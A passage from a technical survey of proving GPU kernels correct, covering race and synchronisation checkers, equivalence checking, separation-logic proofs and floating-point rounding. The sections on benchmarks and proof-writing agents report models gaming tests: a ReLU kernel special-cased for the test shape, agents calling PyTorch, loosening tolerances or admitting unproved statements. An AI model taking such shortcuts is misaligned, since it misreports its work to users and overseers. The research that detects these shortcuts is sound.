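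SentryWard simulates the kernel once and records which phase each counter change and each wait belongs to. It then checks that no other schedule could put them in different phases. WEFT introduced this property, called well-synchronisation, for simpler barriers. To find the fault in the example, SentryWard looks for a group of changes that could happen before the others and bring both counters to zero. Here the group is the first announcement and the end of the first copy. The number of possible groups can grow exponentially, so SentryWard uses a minimum-cut algorithm, a standard graph method, to find the most dangerous one without listing them all.

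Other checks ensure that the kernel sets up each barrier before using it and that consecutive phases can't overlap. A further check is needed because a wait identifies its phase only as odd or even, so a thread that falls behind could mistake one phase for the phase two later. Wu and colleagues prove that a kernel passes all the checks if and only if it is well-synchronised.

### The happens-before graph

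Once the phases are settled, SentryWard builds a graph of every event in the kernel. The start of a copy, its effect on memory and its completion signal are separate events because other threads can act between them. An arrow from one event to another means the first happens before the second in every schedule. A write races with another access to the same memory if no path of arrows connects the two in either direction.

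If the threads that store the final result don't wait for the last multiplication, the barriers still go through their phases correctly, so the kernel is well-synchronised. But no path leads from the matrix unit's write to the threads' reads, so SentryWard reports a race. It also checks that the kernel doesn't release a piece of memory while an operation is still using it.

Some kernels use memory addresses that depend on data, for instance when they look up a location in a table. Volta rejects these kernels. SentryWard accepts them if the user states enough about the table, for example that its entries are all different. It uses an SMT solver to check whether two accesses can overlap.

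In a kernel that passes these checks, each read returns the same value in every schedule. SentryWard can therefore derive one formula per output, as Volta does, and compare it with a PyTorch reference.

### Treating repeated structure once

Volta builds and simplifies a separate formula for each output, which is why larger tiles take so much computation. SentryWard describes repeated parts once. If 128 threads each wait at a barrier and then load one row of a matrix, it stores a single description, "thread t waits, then loads row t", with the range of t. It represents the arrows in the graph as relations between thread numbers.

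SentryWard handles long sums in a similar way. The reference for a matrix multiplication adds the products A[t, k] · B[k, j] for all k from 0 to K − 1. The kernel may add them in chunks of 64, indexing them as 64·i + k′, with k′ from 0 to 63. SentryWard matches the two formulas for a single product and then proves that 64·i + k′ takes each value of k exactly once. The proof of the integer dot product did not establish this condition.

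As a result, computing eight times as many outputs changed the verification time by less than 10% for matrix multiplication, softmax and one type of attention. The time does grow with the length of the sums, roughly in proportion for matrix multiplication and faster for some other kernels. Running updates, such as the one in FlashAttention's softmax, need loop invariants. SentryWard has a fixed set of invariants, so it can't handle a new kind of update until its developers add one.

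### 189 kernel configurations

Wu and colleagues tried SentryWard on 189 configurations from 12 GPU libraries and compilers. A configuration is a kernel with fixed input shapes and a fixed number of threads. People wrote some of the kernels, and compilers or AI agents produced others.

| Outcome | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Flagged for a possible error | 64 |
| Unsupported because of data-dependent branches or loops | 17 |
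| Not proved equivalent to the reference | 2 |
| Out of time or memory | 1 |

Successful proofs took a median of 14.9 seconds. The two kernels that SentryWard couldn't prove equivalent were indeed wrong for some inputs.

Thirteen of the 64 flagged configurations are FlashAttention variants that share two problems, so there are fewer distinct bugs than flagged configurations. Some flagged kernels work correctly in practice. One from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library releases memory without first waiting for a read to finish, but a recent compiler inserts the missing wait. Still, developers confirmed and fixed problems in several libraries, including CUTLASS, FlashInfer and vLLM.

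One of the confirmed bugs was in FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library of attention kernels. In each pass of a loop, two threads that work on the same row of scores exchange their maxima through shared memory. After the loop, they use the same memory cells to exchange their sums. A barrier protects the cells between passes, but there is none after the last pass. If thread 64 gets ahead of thread 0, it can overwrite its maximum with its sum before thread 0 has read the maximum. Thread 0 then uses a sum where it needs a maximum.

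The kernel passed all 1,534 of its test cases on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. When Wu and colleagues inserted a delay before the last read, it gave wrong outputs in 637 of them. The delay doesn't change what the program is supposed to compute, so the kernel had passed earlier only because the timing happened to work. With one more barrier, it passed all 1,534 cases despite the delay.

### One shape at a time

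Both tools need every array size and the number of threads before they start, so a proof applies only to arrays of those sizes and can miss bugs that occur at others. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a kernel from the library flash-linear-attention that processes 4,096 elements per block and doesn't check where the array ends. For an output of 64 elements, it writes the 64 correct values and then 4,032 more beyond the end of the array. With 8,192 elements, the blocks fit the array exactly, so a check at that size would find no error.

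Optimisations based on such proofs have the same limit. Wu and colleagues had SentryWard delete barriers and other synchronisation one at a time, keeping each deletion if the kernel still passed SentryWard's checks for races and synchronisation. This worked for 83 of 95 kernels and removed 37.7% of the synchronisation steps they execute. The kernels typically ran only 1% faster, with a best gain of 15%. A deleted barrier might be necessary for a different input size, so the shorter kernel is known to be safe only for the shape in the proof.

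Volta and SentryWard also reject kernels whose branches or loop lengths depend on the data. Both treat numbers as exact real numbers, so their proofs don't cover rounding. SentryWard assumes that all threads can see a write as soon as it takes effect, but on real GPUs other threads may see it later unless the code includes special instructions.

Within these limits, a library can prove each kernel correct separately for every shape it uses. This is practical when a model's dimensions are fixed and a proof takes seconds, but less so when a service must accept inputs of any length.

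### Racer: 2,408 kernels

Vu and Tan applied equivalence checking to a much larger collection, 2,408 kernels from 41 projects. Their tool, Racer, runs all the blocks of a kernel and can follow several launches in a row, so the two versions can divide the work differently. To save time, it proves one output equal and reuses the proof for other outputs whose formulas differ only in the names of the inputs. For one kernel, 16 proofs covered 2,048 outputs, and the total time fell from 205 to 17 seconds.

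Racer also looks for inputs that make the two kernels' outputs differ. In a faulty vLLM kernel that encodes word positions, one output was c·x₀ − s·x₂, where the reference had c·x₀ − s·x₁. These differ by s·(x₁ − x₂), so Racer can set s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 to get a difference of 1, which proves that the kernels aren't equivalent.

Racer proved 1,698 kernels equivalent to a reference for at least one configuration and found no sign of an error in any other configuration. It could not analyse 499 kernels, some because of data-dependent branches. The study found 82 bugs, 76 previously unknown, and developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. Vu and Tan sorted the bugs by the main reason tests miss them.

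| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only special inputs trigger it | 7 | A kernel keeps inputs exactly equal to a threshold instead of replacing them with zero |
| It depends on conditions that tests don't vary | 11 | A kernel adds to a memory cell without first setting it to zero |
| It affects memory outside the output | 6 | The kernel that writes past the end of its array |
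| The error is within the test's tolerance | 6 | A kernel calculates a slightly wrong variance |
| Other reasons | 52 | Tests skip the faulty code, or a race depends on timing |

The variance bug is in FlagGems, a library of kernels for language models. Its code stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v later, the code should calculate 1/r² − ε, but it calculates 1/r² + ε. The result is too large by 2ε, which looks like rounding error in a test but is easy to see in exact arithmetic, where nothing is rounded.

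Vu and Tan estimate that even testing every possible input would catch only 47 of the 82 bugs. Volta detected only 9, mostly because it doesn't support instructions that the other kernels use. However, the comparison includes only bugs that Racer helped find, so it can't show which bugs Racer misses. An AI agent also drafted some of the references, and proving that a kernel matches a wrong reference would do little to show that the kernel is correct.

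### RESOLVE: testing the concurrency, proving the arithmetic

Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, give up some certainty to cover kernels that no verifier supports. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the kernel many times on the same input, with delays added at places where threads might conflict. Any difference in the results, down to a single bit, counts as a failure.
2. Have an AI agent rewrite the kernel and its reference as simpler programs with as little concurrency as possible. Each simpler program must match its original bit for bit in every test.
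3. Have agents translate the simpler programs into a verification language and prove that both meet the same specification over the real numbers.

The delays have the same purpose as the one that exposed the FlashMLA bug. RESOLVE inserts them into the final machine code, so it doesn't need the source code. To decide where to put them, it first records which memory accesses overlap. Of 100 AI-written kernels, 41 had no possible conflicts and needed no delays. This step took a median of 88 seconds per kernel.

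RESOLVE found two incorrect kernels among the AI-written ones, all of which had already passed ordinary tests with a tolerance. It also found four new problems, including two clear bugs, in "mega-kernels", which run an entire model in a single launch. In all four, the conflict was in global memory, between different blocks, so Volta wouldn't detect it because it checks only one block.

Only the third step is a proof. Tests link the original kernel to its simpler version, and they could miss a race that the delays don't trigger or a simplification that differs from the original only on untested inputs. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues reduce the second risk by testing extreme values, ties and unusual lengths. They also have the agents write the specification from the reference alone, so a mistake in the optimised kernel can't be copied into the specification.

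## Proving GPU kernels with contracts and proof assistants

Volta and SentryWard do not handle kernels whose branches or loop lengths depend on the data. Such kernels can still be proved correct if a person or an AI states which thread may use which memory and why each loop computes the right value. With these statements, a single proof can also cover many array sizes. These proofs are long, and one recent example takes about 17,000 lines for 98 instructions.

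### Permissions in VerCors

VerCors is a deductive verifier for concurrent programs, including programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU code. Its central idea is that every memory location has a permission that threads can divide among themselves (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, *ProofWright*, 2025). A thread needs the whole permission to write to the location, and any fraction of it to read. The fractions never add up to more than 1, which rules out data races because no other thread can access a location while one thread can write to it.

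The kernel below, simplified from one in their paper, multiplies two N × N matrices A and B, stored row by row. Each thread computes the entry of the product C at its own row and col.

```
requires: read permission for every entry of A and B
requires: if row < N and col < N,
          write permission for C[row·N + col]

if row < N and col < N:
    sum := 0
    k := 0
    while k < N:              invariant: 0 ≤ k ≤ N
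        sum := sum + A[row·N + k] · B[k·N + col]
        k := k + 1
    C[row·N + col] := sum
```

VerCors turns the annotated kernel into formulas for the solver Z3. One formula requires every access to stay inside its array. For A this holds because row·N + k is at most (N − 1)·N + (N − 1) = N² − 1. Another requires that no two threads claim the same entry of C. This holds because if row·N + col = row′·N + col′, then col and col′ are both the remainder when that index is divided by N, so col = col′ and therefore row = row′.

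The test at the start is necessary because a program launches whole blocks, which together usually contain more threads than C has entries. Suppose N = 100 and the programmer leaves out "col < N" in both the code and the contract. The contract then assigns C[100] to both the thread with row 0 and col 100 and the thread with row 1 and col 0. Two threads can't both hold the whole permission for the same entry, so the proof fails.

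At a barrier, threads can exchange permissions. In the four-thread softmax kernel, thread t starts with the whole permission for buf[t]. At the barrier it gives this up and receives a quarter of the permission for each of the four cells, so every thread can read all of them. Without the barrier, thread 0 has no permission for buf[3], so VerCors rejects its read of that cell without simulating any schedule.

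The contract above guarantees only that the kernel has no data races or out-of-bounds accesses. A kernel that stored 0 in every entry of C would satisfy it. To prove that C is the product, we must add a postcondition that gives the formula for each entry, and extend the invariant to state that `sum` equals the total of the first k products.

Permissions also work when addresses come from data. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-optimised kernel that looks up positions in a table, copies the cache entries at those positions, and sets them to zero. If the table lists a position twice, two blocks use the same entry, and the second may copy zeros instead of the original value. VerCors rejected the assertion that the two blocks use different addresses. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer doesn't detect this kind of global-memory race. A precondition that all positions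 differ would rule out the race, but every caller would then have to guarantee that they do.

### Dependent types and separation logic in Kuiper

*Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) presents a language designed for proof, built on the verification language F*. Instead of annotating CUDA, the programmer writes the kernel and its proof together in Kuiper, which then generates the CUDA code.

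Kuiper has dependent types, which can refer to values. Examples are "a matrix with m rows and k columns" and "a whole number less than k". A multiplication function can require that its first matrix has as many columns as the second has rows, so the type checker rejects code that multiplies a 3 × 4 matrix by a 5 × 2 matrix. It also rejects an array access whose index might be too large.

For memory, Kuiper uses separation logic, which also underlies the permissions in VerCors. The assertion x ↦ 5 means that the current thread owns location x and that x contains 5. P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for separate parts of memory. The main rule for two pieces of code running in parallel is:

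if {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ ∗ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}

Pieces of code that work on separate memory can't interfere with each other, so it is enough to prove each piece correct separately. Kuiper extends this rule to a whole kernel launch. For a kernel that multiplies matrices A and B to get C, the programmer proves that an arbitrary thread computes its own entry of C correctly, then combines the results for all threads to prove that C is the product of A and B.

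Some kernels have no such neat division. To add up an array, each thread might add one element to a shared total, in an unknown order. The additions are atomic, so no other thread can change the total between the read and the write. The proof gives each element a ghost flag, which its thread sets as it adds the element. The invariant is that the total equals the sum of the elements whose flags are set. Each addition preserves this, whatever the order, and at the end all the flags are set, so the total is the sum of the whole array.

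Kuiper proofs can treat matrix sizes, memory layouts and tile sizes as variables, whereas Volta and SentryWard need a new run for each shape. Martínez and colleagues generated 716 versions of one matrix multiplication from a single proof and measured their speed. The best ran about nine times as fast as the worst. On three GPUs, it reached 87%, 78% and 40% of the speed of NVIDIA's library. The 40% was on the A100, where background copies, which Kuiper didn't yet support, can greatly affect speed.

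That kernel takes 2,738 lines in Kuiper and becomes 137 lines of CUDA, a ratio of 20 to 1. The plain version of matrix multiplication takes 393 lines in Kuiper and becomes 41 lines of CUDA. Both rely on about 23,000 lines of shared library and framework code.

### Modelling PTX in Lean

Koska and colleagues work one level lower, on PTX. NVIDIA's rules for PTX memory take a finished set of reads and writes and determine which values the reads could have returned. They don't describe how a program produces those reads and writes, which is a problem if a thread's next step depends on a value it has just read.

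In the Lean model, each thread therefore runs alone. Whenever it reads from memory, an "oracle" supplies the value, which at first can be anything. Fixing these values also fixes the thread's branches and loops. The model records what each thread does, then checks whether the records are consistent with each other and with NVIDIA's rules.

Suppose x starts at 0. Thread 0 writes 1 to x, both threads pass a barrier, and thread 1 reads x. The oracle may return 7 for the read, but that run is inconsistent because no thread wrote 7. Returning 0 is also inconsistent because the barrier puts the write of 1 before the read, so the read must return 1. Without the barrier, the read and the write would race, and the model would no longer guarantee that result.

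One of their kernels assigns work through a counter, as kernels that run an entire model often do. Two threads in different blocks each add 1 to the counter atomically and receive its old value. The thread that receives 0 writes x = 1, and the thread that receives 1 writes y = 2. Volta would reject this kernel because the branch depends on a value from memory. In the proof, the oracle could at first give each thread any number, but the rules for atomic operations require that one thread receive 0 and the other 1. Whichever thread receives 0, each output has exactly one writer, so x ends as 1, y as 2 and the counter as 2.

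### Why they also prove that an execution exists

The main theorem for each kernel is that every consistent, complete execution gives the right output. If no such execution existed, the theorem would be vacuous (true but worthless), like a contract with an impossible precondition. That could happen if the kernel never finished, or if two of the model's consistency rules contradicted each other.

Koska and colleagues guard against this by constructing, for every launch that meets the preconditions, one complete execution that obeys all the rules. This doesn't prove that every run finishes, because a thread that waits in a loop for a signal might still wait forever.

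### What the Lean proofs cost

The seven kernels have 454 instructions and 34,034 lines of proof, an average of 75 lines per instruction. Ampere and Hopper are two generations of NVIDIA GPU.

| Kernel | Instructions | Lines of proof | Lines per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, one thread per output | 67 | 2,045 | 31 |
| Matrix multiplication, one thread per output | 42 | 1,923 | 46 |
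| Mixture of experts | 120 | 5,722 | 48 |
| Matrix multiplication for Ampere | 94 | 5,418 | 58 |
| Work counter | 15 | 876 | 58 |
| αx + β for each element | 18 | 1,077 | 60 |
| Matrix multiplication for Hopper | 98 | 16,973 | 173 |

Coordination seems to lengthen proofs more than difficult mathematics does. The FlashAttention kernel, whose threads don't exchange data, has the lowest ratio of proof to code, lower even than the kernel that only computes αx + β. The two tiled matrix multiplication kernels are almost the same length, but the proof for the Hopper kernel is three times as long as the other proof. The Hopper kernel alternates between two sets of buffers, which background copies refill, and its proof has to show that each copy finishes before the matrix unit uses the data.

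Lean checks the 34,034 lines, but a reader still has to trust the 2,629 lines of definitions that make up the model, along with each kernel's specification and preconditions.

Koska and colleagues wrote the PTX by hand to keep it simple. Compilers rearrange arithmetic and merge functions in ways that make proofs harder, so verifying the code that AI systems actually run may take more work than these proofs did. They also modeled only 81 forms of instruction and assumed that the later translation from PTX to machine code is correct.

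### Generated kernels that pass tests and are wrong

The main reason to write such long proofs is that tests are unreliable. Much of the evidence for this unreliability comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a language model must write a fast GPU version of a PyTorch program. KernelBench accepts a kernel if its outputs are close enough to PyTorch's on a few random inputs.

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found that a softmax kernel that returns only zeros passes. The test uses rows of 393,216 scores between 0 and 1. Each exponential is therefore at least 1 and less than e, so no output can exceed

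e / 393,216 ≈ 0.000007

The test tolerates errors of 0.0001, more than ten times as large. A kernel with a missing barrier and one that skipped half the outputs also passed. The tests can also reject good code. A textbook matrix multiplication failed a task because it added numbers in a different order from PyTorch and so rounded differently.

Some models exploit such gaps. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that returns its input unchanged if the input has the shape used in the test. The test inputs are never negative, so the output is correct, and the benchmark records a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with negated, larger and smaller inputs, and report that shortcuts of this kind affected 11.6% of the problems.

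Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 2,638 generated kernels that another system had already accepted. They found that 39.5% were wrong whatever tolerance was chosen. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues found two incorrect kernels among 100, both of which contained no computation.

Better tests would catch all of these. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually fix the array shape and number format, so varying both would help too. But Martínez and Sorensen note that a kernel could compute softmax correctly on every input except one secret input. Random tests would almost certainly miss that error, while an attempt to prove that the kernel meets its full specification would fail.

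### AI systems that write the proofs

ProofWright uses a language model to write VerCors annotations. If VerCors rejects them, the model uses the error message to revise them. On AI-written kernels for the 100 simplest KernelBench tasks, ProofWright proved 74 free of data races and out-of-bounds accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. The solver was too unstable to verify another 17, and the model failed to find suitable permissions for the other nine.

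The number of kernels the model proved depended heavily on its instructional material, because models' training data contained little VerCors code. With only a condensed manual and examples of repaired errors, the model proved no kernels. With ten worked examples, it proved 13. It proved 74 with a guide that it wrote itself and extended after successful proofs.

ProofWright could prove the output correct for only 14 kernels, all simple ones in which each thread computes one output independently. Half a year later, Martínez and Sorensen had Claude models write Kuiper kernels for all 100 tasks, each with a proof that its output is correct. Most of the specifications ignore rounding, however, and the kernels are not yet fast. Much of the effort went into shared components. Once a model had used them to build a mean squared error kernel and prove it correct, three other loss functions needed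 only about 60 lines each.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, combine VerCors with Lean proofs about 32-bit floating-point numbers.

KernelArmor extends VerCors to background copies, matrix units and other features of fast kernels. Its developers tested it on 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels, with GPT-6 Astra writing the annotations. It proved 11.4% of the programs safe, reported potential bugs in 78.6%, and was inconclusive on the rest. Some of the potential bugs may never occur in practice. One kernel reads eight bias values at a time and is incorrect if there is only one. In a separate trial, an AI system optimised kernels with KernelArmor checking its work. All 77 runs ended with a verified kernel, and the average speedup was 99% of what the system achieved without the checks.

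Proving what a kernel computes still takes much more time and computation than proving it safe. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tried their full process on 14 kernels and succeeded with 11. The process can run unattended, but the median kernel took 143 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens, mostly because the model processes the context again each time it revises a proof.

### What is left to people

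A proof checker catches mistakes in a proof but does not check that the theorem is the one the user wanted. In ProofWright's ReLU example, the Rocq proof concerns (x + |x|)/2, which equals ReLU(x), and a language model translates this formula into a postcondition for VerCors. As printed in the paper, both the postcondition and the GPU code lack the brackets, giving x + |x|/2. For x = 2 this is 3, but ReLU(2) is 2. This may only be a misprint, but VerCors would not detect such an error, since the code and the postcondition agree.

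Models also cheat on proofs. Martínez and Sorensen report that early on, their agents submitted programs that simply called PyTorch, and wrote their own tests with looser tolerances. An agent could also use the F* command "admit", which accepts a statement without proof, so Martínez and Sorensen searched every file for such commands and had a person review each solution. A model could also change the code to make the proof easier. To prevent this, KernelArmor removes the annotations and checks that the remaining code is byte-for-byte identical to the original.

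In a much larger project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system, with Claude Code writing the proofs (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The system has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 183 per instruction, although that total includes the framework and several user programs. The project took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

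The project averaged nearly 16,000 lines of proof a day, more than any small team could write by hand. Kaashoek and Zeldovich left the checking to Rocq and worked on the overall design, the intermediate specifications and directing the agents, with prompts about three times as long as their paper. Human effort now depends less on the number of lines than on how hard it is to specify what the code should do.

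### How to read a claim of proof

"Verified" may mean only that a kernel is safe, as with ProofWright's 74 kernels. The softmax kernel that returns only zeros could pass a safety check. The theorem for xv6 is stronger because it specifies what may appear on the screen after certain commands, but it doesn't require the system to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 shows that it does print.

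ProofWright's model sets the preconditions itself and often fixes the thread block size, for example at 256 threads. If a program launches the kernel with 128 threads per block, the proof no longer applies, so someone also has to check the calling code. Kuiper can verify the launch together with the kernel, but in the KernelBench solutions, short pieces of unverified code still connect the two to PyTorch.

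CUDA has no official formal definition, so every formal model of it is an interpretation of NVIDIA's documentation. CUDA requires threads to meet at the same barrier instruction, but Kuiper checks only that they pass the same number of barriers, so it can accept a kernel that CUDA forbids. Where the documentation is ambiguous, Koska and colleagues allow more behaviours, so that a wrong guess is more likely to block a valid proof than to permit a false one. They also assume that the kernel never does anything PTX leaves undefined, such as certain misaligned accesses. Even official models can contain mistakes, and the xv6 project found one in the RISC-V model it used.

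VerCors and Kuiper rely on the solver Z3, so a bug in Z3, like the one in Alt-Ergo, could let a false statement through. Proofs in Lean and Rocq avoid this risk, but they can still rest on an unproved assumption. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and for the PTX proofs it lists only its three standard axioms. The Kuiper solutions to KernelBench still contain a few unproved statements about which parts of the GPU can access which memory.

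Even a harmless edit can break a proof that depends on a solver. In one of ProofWright's kernels, VerCors could verify a sum of two products but not a sum of four, although all the memory accesses were valid. The team repaired the proof by manually limiting which facts the solver could use. How much work a change causes depends on what the theorem covers.

| Change | What to prove again |
|---|---|
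| New weights in the same format and shape | Nothing |
| New tile size or memory layout | Nothing in Kuiper, if the new values meet the proof's conditions; Volta and SentryWard need another run |
| A change to the kernel's code | The kernel, with whatever repairs the old annotations or proof need |
| A new compiler version | Nothing for a proof about CUDA or PTX, which trusts the compiler; for xv6, any code whose compiled bytes change |
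| A new GPU instruction | Any kernel that uses it, once someone has added the instruction to the machine model |
| A correction to the machine model | Every kernel whose proof relies on the corrected part |

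## Choosing between real and floating-point arithmetic in the proof

Most of the GPU proofs described so far treat a kernel's numbers as exact real numbers, but GPUs normally compute in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds nearly every result. (Integer kernels avoid the problem because integer addition is exact.) A proof can account for the rounding, but it will then rule out many of the optimisations that make kernels fast.

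### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number p of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets its scale. If the exact result z of an operation needs more than p digits, the hardware usually returns the nearest number that fits, written fl(z). In a tie it picks the neighbour whose last digit is 0. Unless z is extremely large or small,

fl(z) = z·(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u = 2⁻ᵖ

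The number u is called the unit roundoff. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives it as 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit Float32 and, for the 16-bit formats, 2⁻¹¹ for fp16 and 2⁻⁸ for bf16. Many kernels store their data in 16 bits but add in Float32.

In bf16, every whole number up to 256 fits exactly, but between 256 and 512 only the even ones do. The number 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the tie rule rounds it to 256. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

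(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

If a program using bfloat16 starts at 256 and adds 256 ones, one at a time, the total stays at 256. If it adds the ones together in pairs first, it gets the correct total, 512. The same problem occurs in float32 once the total reaches 16,777,216.

### Why correct kernels differ in their last bits

A GPU kernel splits a long sum among its threads, and each way of splitting it adds the numbers in a different order. Driscoll and colleagues write that this is why optimised kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues list other causes of mismatch. A compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Two kernels may approximate exp differently, and the GPU's matrix units add in their own order and precision.

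The reference may also be less accurate than the kernel. In one bf16 calculation from a normalisation layer, Shi found that a kernel from the open-source library Liger-Kernel returned 0.00146484, where the exact answer is about 0.00146491. The PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high.

Anyone who wants to prove such a kernel correct has to choose an arithmetic for the proof.

| Arithmetic in the proof | Advantage | Cost |
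|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Accepts reordered sums and other algebraic changes | Ignores rounding, overflow and special values |
| Exact Float32 | Covers every bit of the output | Rejects most reordered sums, and is hard to automate |
| Exact Float32, with exp and similar functions left unknown | Doesn't depend on how a chip computes exp | Also rejects changes that use the laws of exponents |
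| Real numbers plus a worst-case error bound | Accepts reordered sums and limits the error | The limit is often too loose to be useful |

### The case for real numbers

Driscoll and colleagues chose real numbers for Volta because a sound floating-point checker would probably reject many heavily optimised kernels. Programmers and compilers treat the values as real numbers when they optimise, so a proof over the reals checks the optimisation under the same assumption.

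Koska and colleagues give a different reason for using real numbers in their Lean model of PTX. A kernel either computes the right formula or doesn't, and the answer is the same for every user, but the acceptable amount of rounding error depends on the application. Asking how accurate a kernel is also makes little sense if it computes the wrong formula. They leave open whether a kernel's rounding would make a model less accurate or disrupt its training.

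Exact arithmetic can also expose bugs that rounding hides, such as the variance bug in FlagGems.

### What a proof over the reals can miss

The two softmax kernels that Volta proved equivalent can give very different results on a GPU. The largest Float32 number is about 3.4·10³⁸, but exp(100) is about 2.7·10⁴³. If one score is 100, the plain kernel gets infinity for both that score's exponential and the sum. Dividing one by the other gives NaN ("not a number"). The FlashAttention version subtracts the largest score first, so no exponential exceeds 1 and the result is correct. Replacing the plain kernel with the FlashAttention version is therefore an improvement, but a proof over the reals would also justify the opposite replacement.

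A proof in real arithmetic can also miss a loss of precision. Shi describes a bug in Liger-Kernel's layer normalisation, which saved the mean and another statistic in the input's low-precision format. If the proof treats every stored number as exact, changing the format has no effect, so the faulty and corrected versions look the same.

Even a simple property of one function can fail. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each number in a layer:

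softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

Over the reals SoftSign never decreases, because its slope, 1/(|x| + 1)², is always positive. In Float32, softsign(15) is 15/16 = 0.9375 exactly. Now take a slightly larger input, x = 15 + 3·2⁻²⁰, or about 15.000003, which Float32 can also store exactly:

1. The denominator should be 16 + 3·2⁻²⁰. Just above 16, neighbouring Float32 numbers are 2·2⁻²⁰ apart, so this is a tie, and the hardware rounds it up to 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰.
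2. Dividing x by this larger denominator gives about 0.937499955.
3. The nearest Float32 number is 0.9375 − 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.93749994.

When the input increased, the output fell by only 0.00000006, but that is enough to make the statement "SoftSign never decreases" false for the code. Discrepancies like this can also invalidate proofs about whole networks.

When the input rises, the computed output can fall, but by at most about 4u, or 0.00000024. The addition and the division each introduce a relative error of at most about u, so each computed value is within about 2u of the true one.

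### Exact Float32 and unknown functions

A proof that two programs agree in every bit has to model each rounding. This is possible for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, because the IEEE 754 standard fixes their results exactly. The standard only recommends correct rounding for functions such as exp. The value of exp(x) can lie extremely close to the midpoint between two floating-point numbers, and there is no simple way to know in advance how many extra digits are needed to tell which is nearer. Different libraries therefore return slightly different results for these functions.

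In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi treat exp as an "opaque" function, about which the proof may assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is enough for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The kernel and the reference both apply exp to −x, then do the same addition and division, so they agree whatever exp returns.

If the kernel computed exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)) instead, the proof would fail. The two expressions are equal over the reals, but showing this requires the law exp(a)·exp(b) = exp(a + b), which floating-point arithmetic doesn't always obey. This method also can't prove that the two softmax kernels are equivalent, because their equivalence relies on the same law.

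Treating functions as opaque can catch a substitution that changes the output. In one kernel, a model replaced expf, CUDA's standard exponential, with the faster and less accurate \_\_expf. The proof failed because it treated the two as different unknown functions, and the model switched back to expf. But the theorem applies to running code only if PyTorch and the kernel use the same exp. They do if both call the same routine on the same GPU, but they may not if the reference runs on a CPU.

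Exact floating-point proofs are hard to automate without such simplifications. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to small networks. On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%.

### Thirty kernels proved in Float32

Browne, Lee and Salvi tested their method on 30 KernelBench problems, chosen from those their translators could handle. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a CUDA kernel for each problem. One translator turned the PyTorch reference into a Lean specification, and another turned the kernel into a Lean program. The solver cvc5 then tried to prove that the program agrees with the specification. If it failed, a second AI agent had 300 seconds to try. VerCors separately checked the CUDA code for data races and invalid memory accesses. Each model had five rounds,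 with feedback after each, and a kernel had to pass both checks in the same round.

Each cell gives the number of problems that passed the equivalence check, the safety check, and both together.

| Type of problem | Problems | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input per output, such as ReLU | 11 | 6 / 11 / 6 | 11 / 11 / 11 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 / 6 / 4 | 8 / 5 / 5 |
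| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 1 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 3 / 3 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 / 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **18 / 23 / 11** | **30 / 23 / 22** |

Opus 5 passed both checks on twice as many problems as GPT-5.6 Terra, and the difference came entirely from the equivalence proofs. GPT-5.6 Terra often wrote kernels that were close to the reference but not identical in every bit. Each model ran only once, so part of the gap may be chance. The runs took about 14 hours for GPT-5.6 Terra and 9 for Opus 5 on one workstation without a GPU.

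The equivalence proofs cover a sequential translation of each kernel, not the parallel CUDA code. The translator assumes that the kernel has no data races and arranges the work of all the threads into one ordered program. The VerCors check is meant to justify that assumption. The evidence is incomplete for the eight problems where no single Opus 5 kernel passed both checks. The translator is also unproved, but it is deterministic, so people can inspect it.

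The specification for the matrix problems fixes the order of the additions, so a kernel that splits each dot product among several threads would usually fail to meet it, even if it were correct by any practical standard. Browne, Lee and Salvi weren't trying to produce fast kernels, so the 30 equivalence proofs don't show that the method would work on optimised ones. PyTorch may also add in a different order from the Lean specification when it runs on a GPU, so a proved kernel won't necessarily match PyTorch's output bit for bit.

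### Negative zero and NaN

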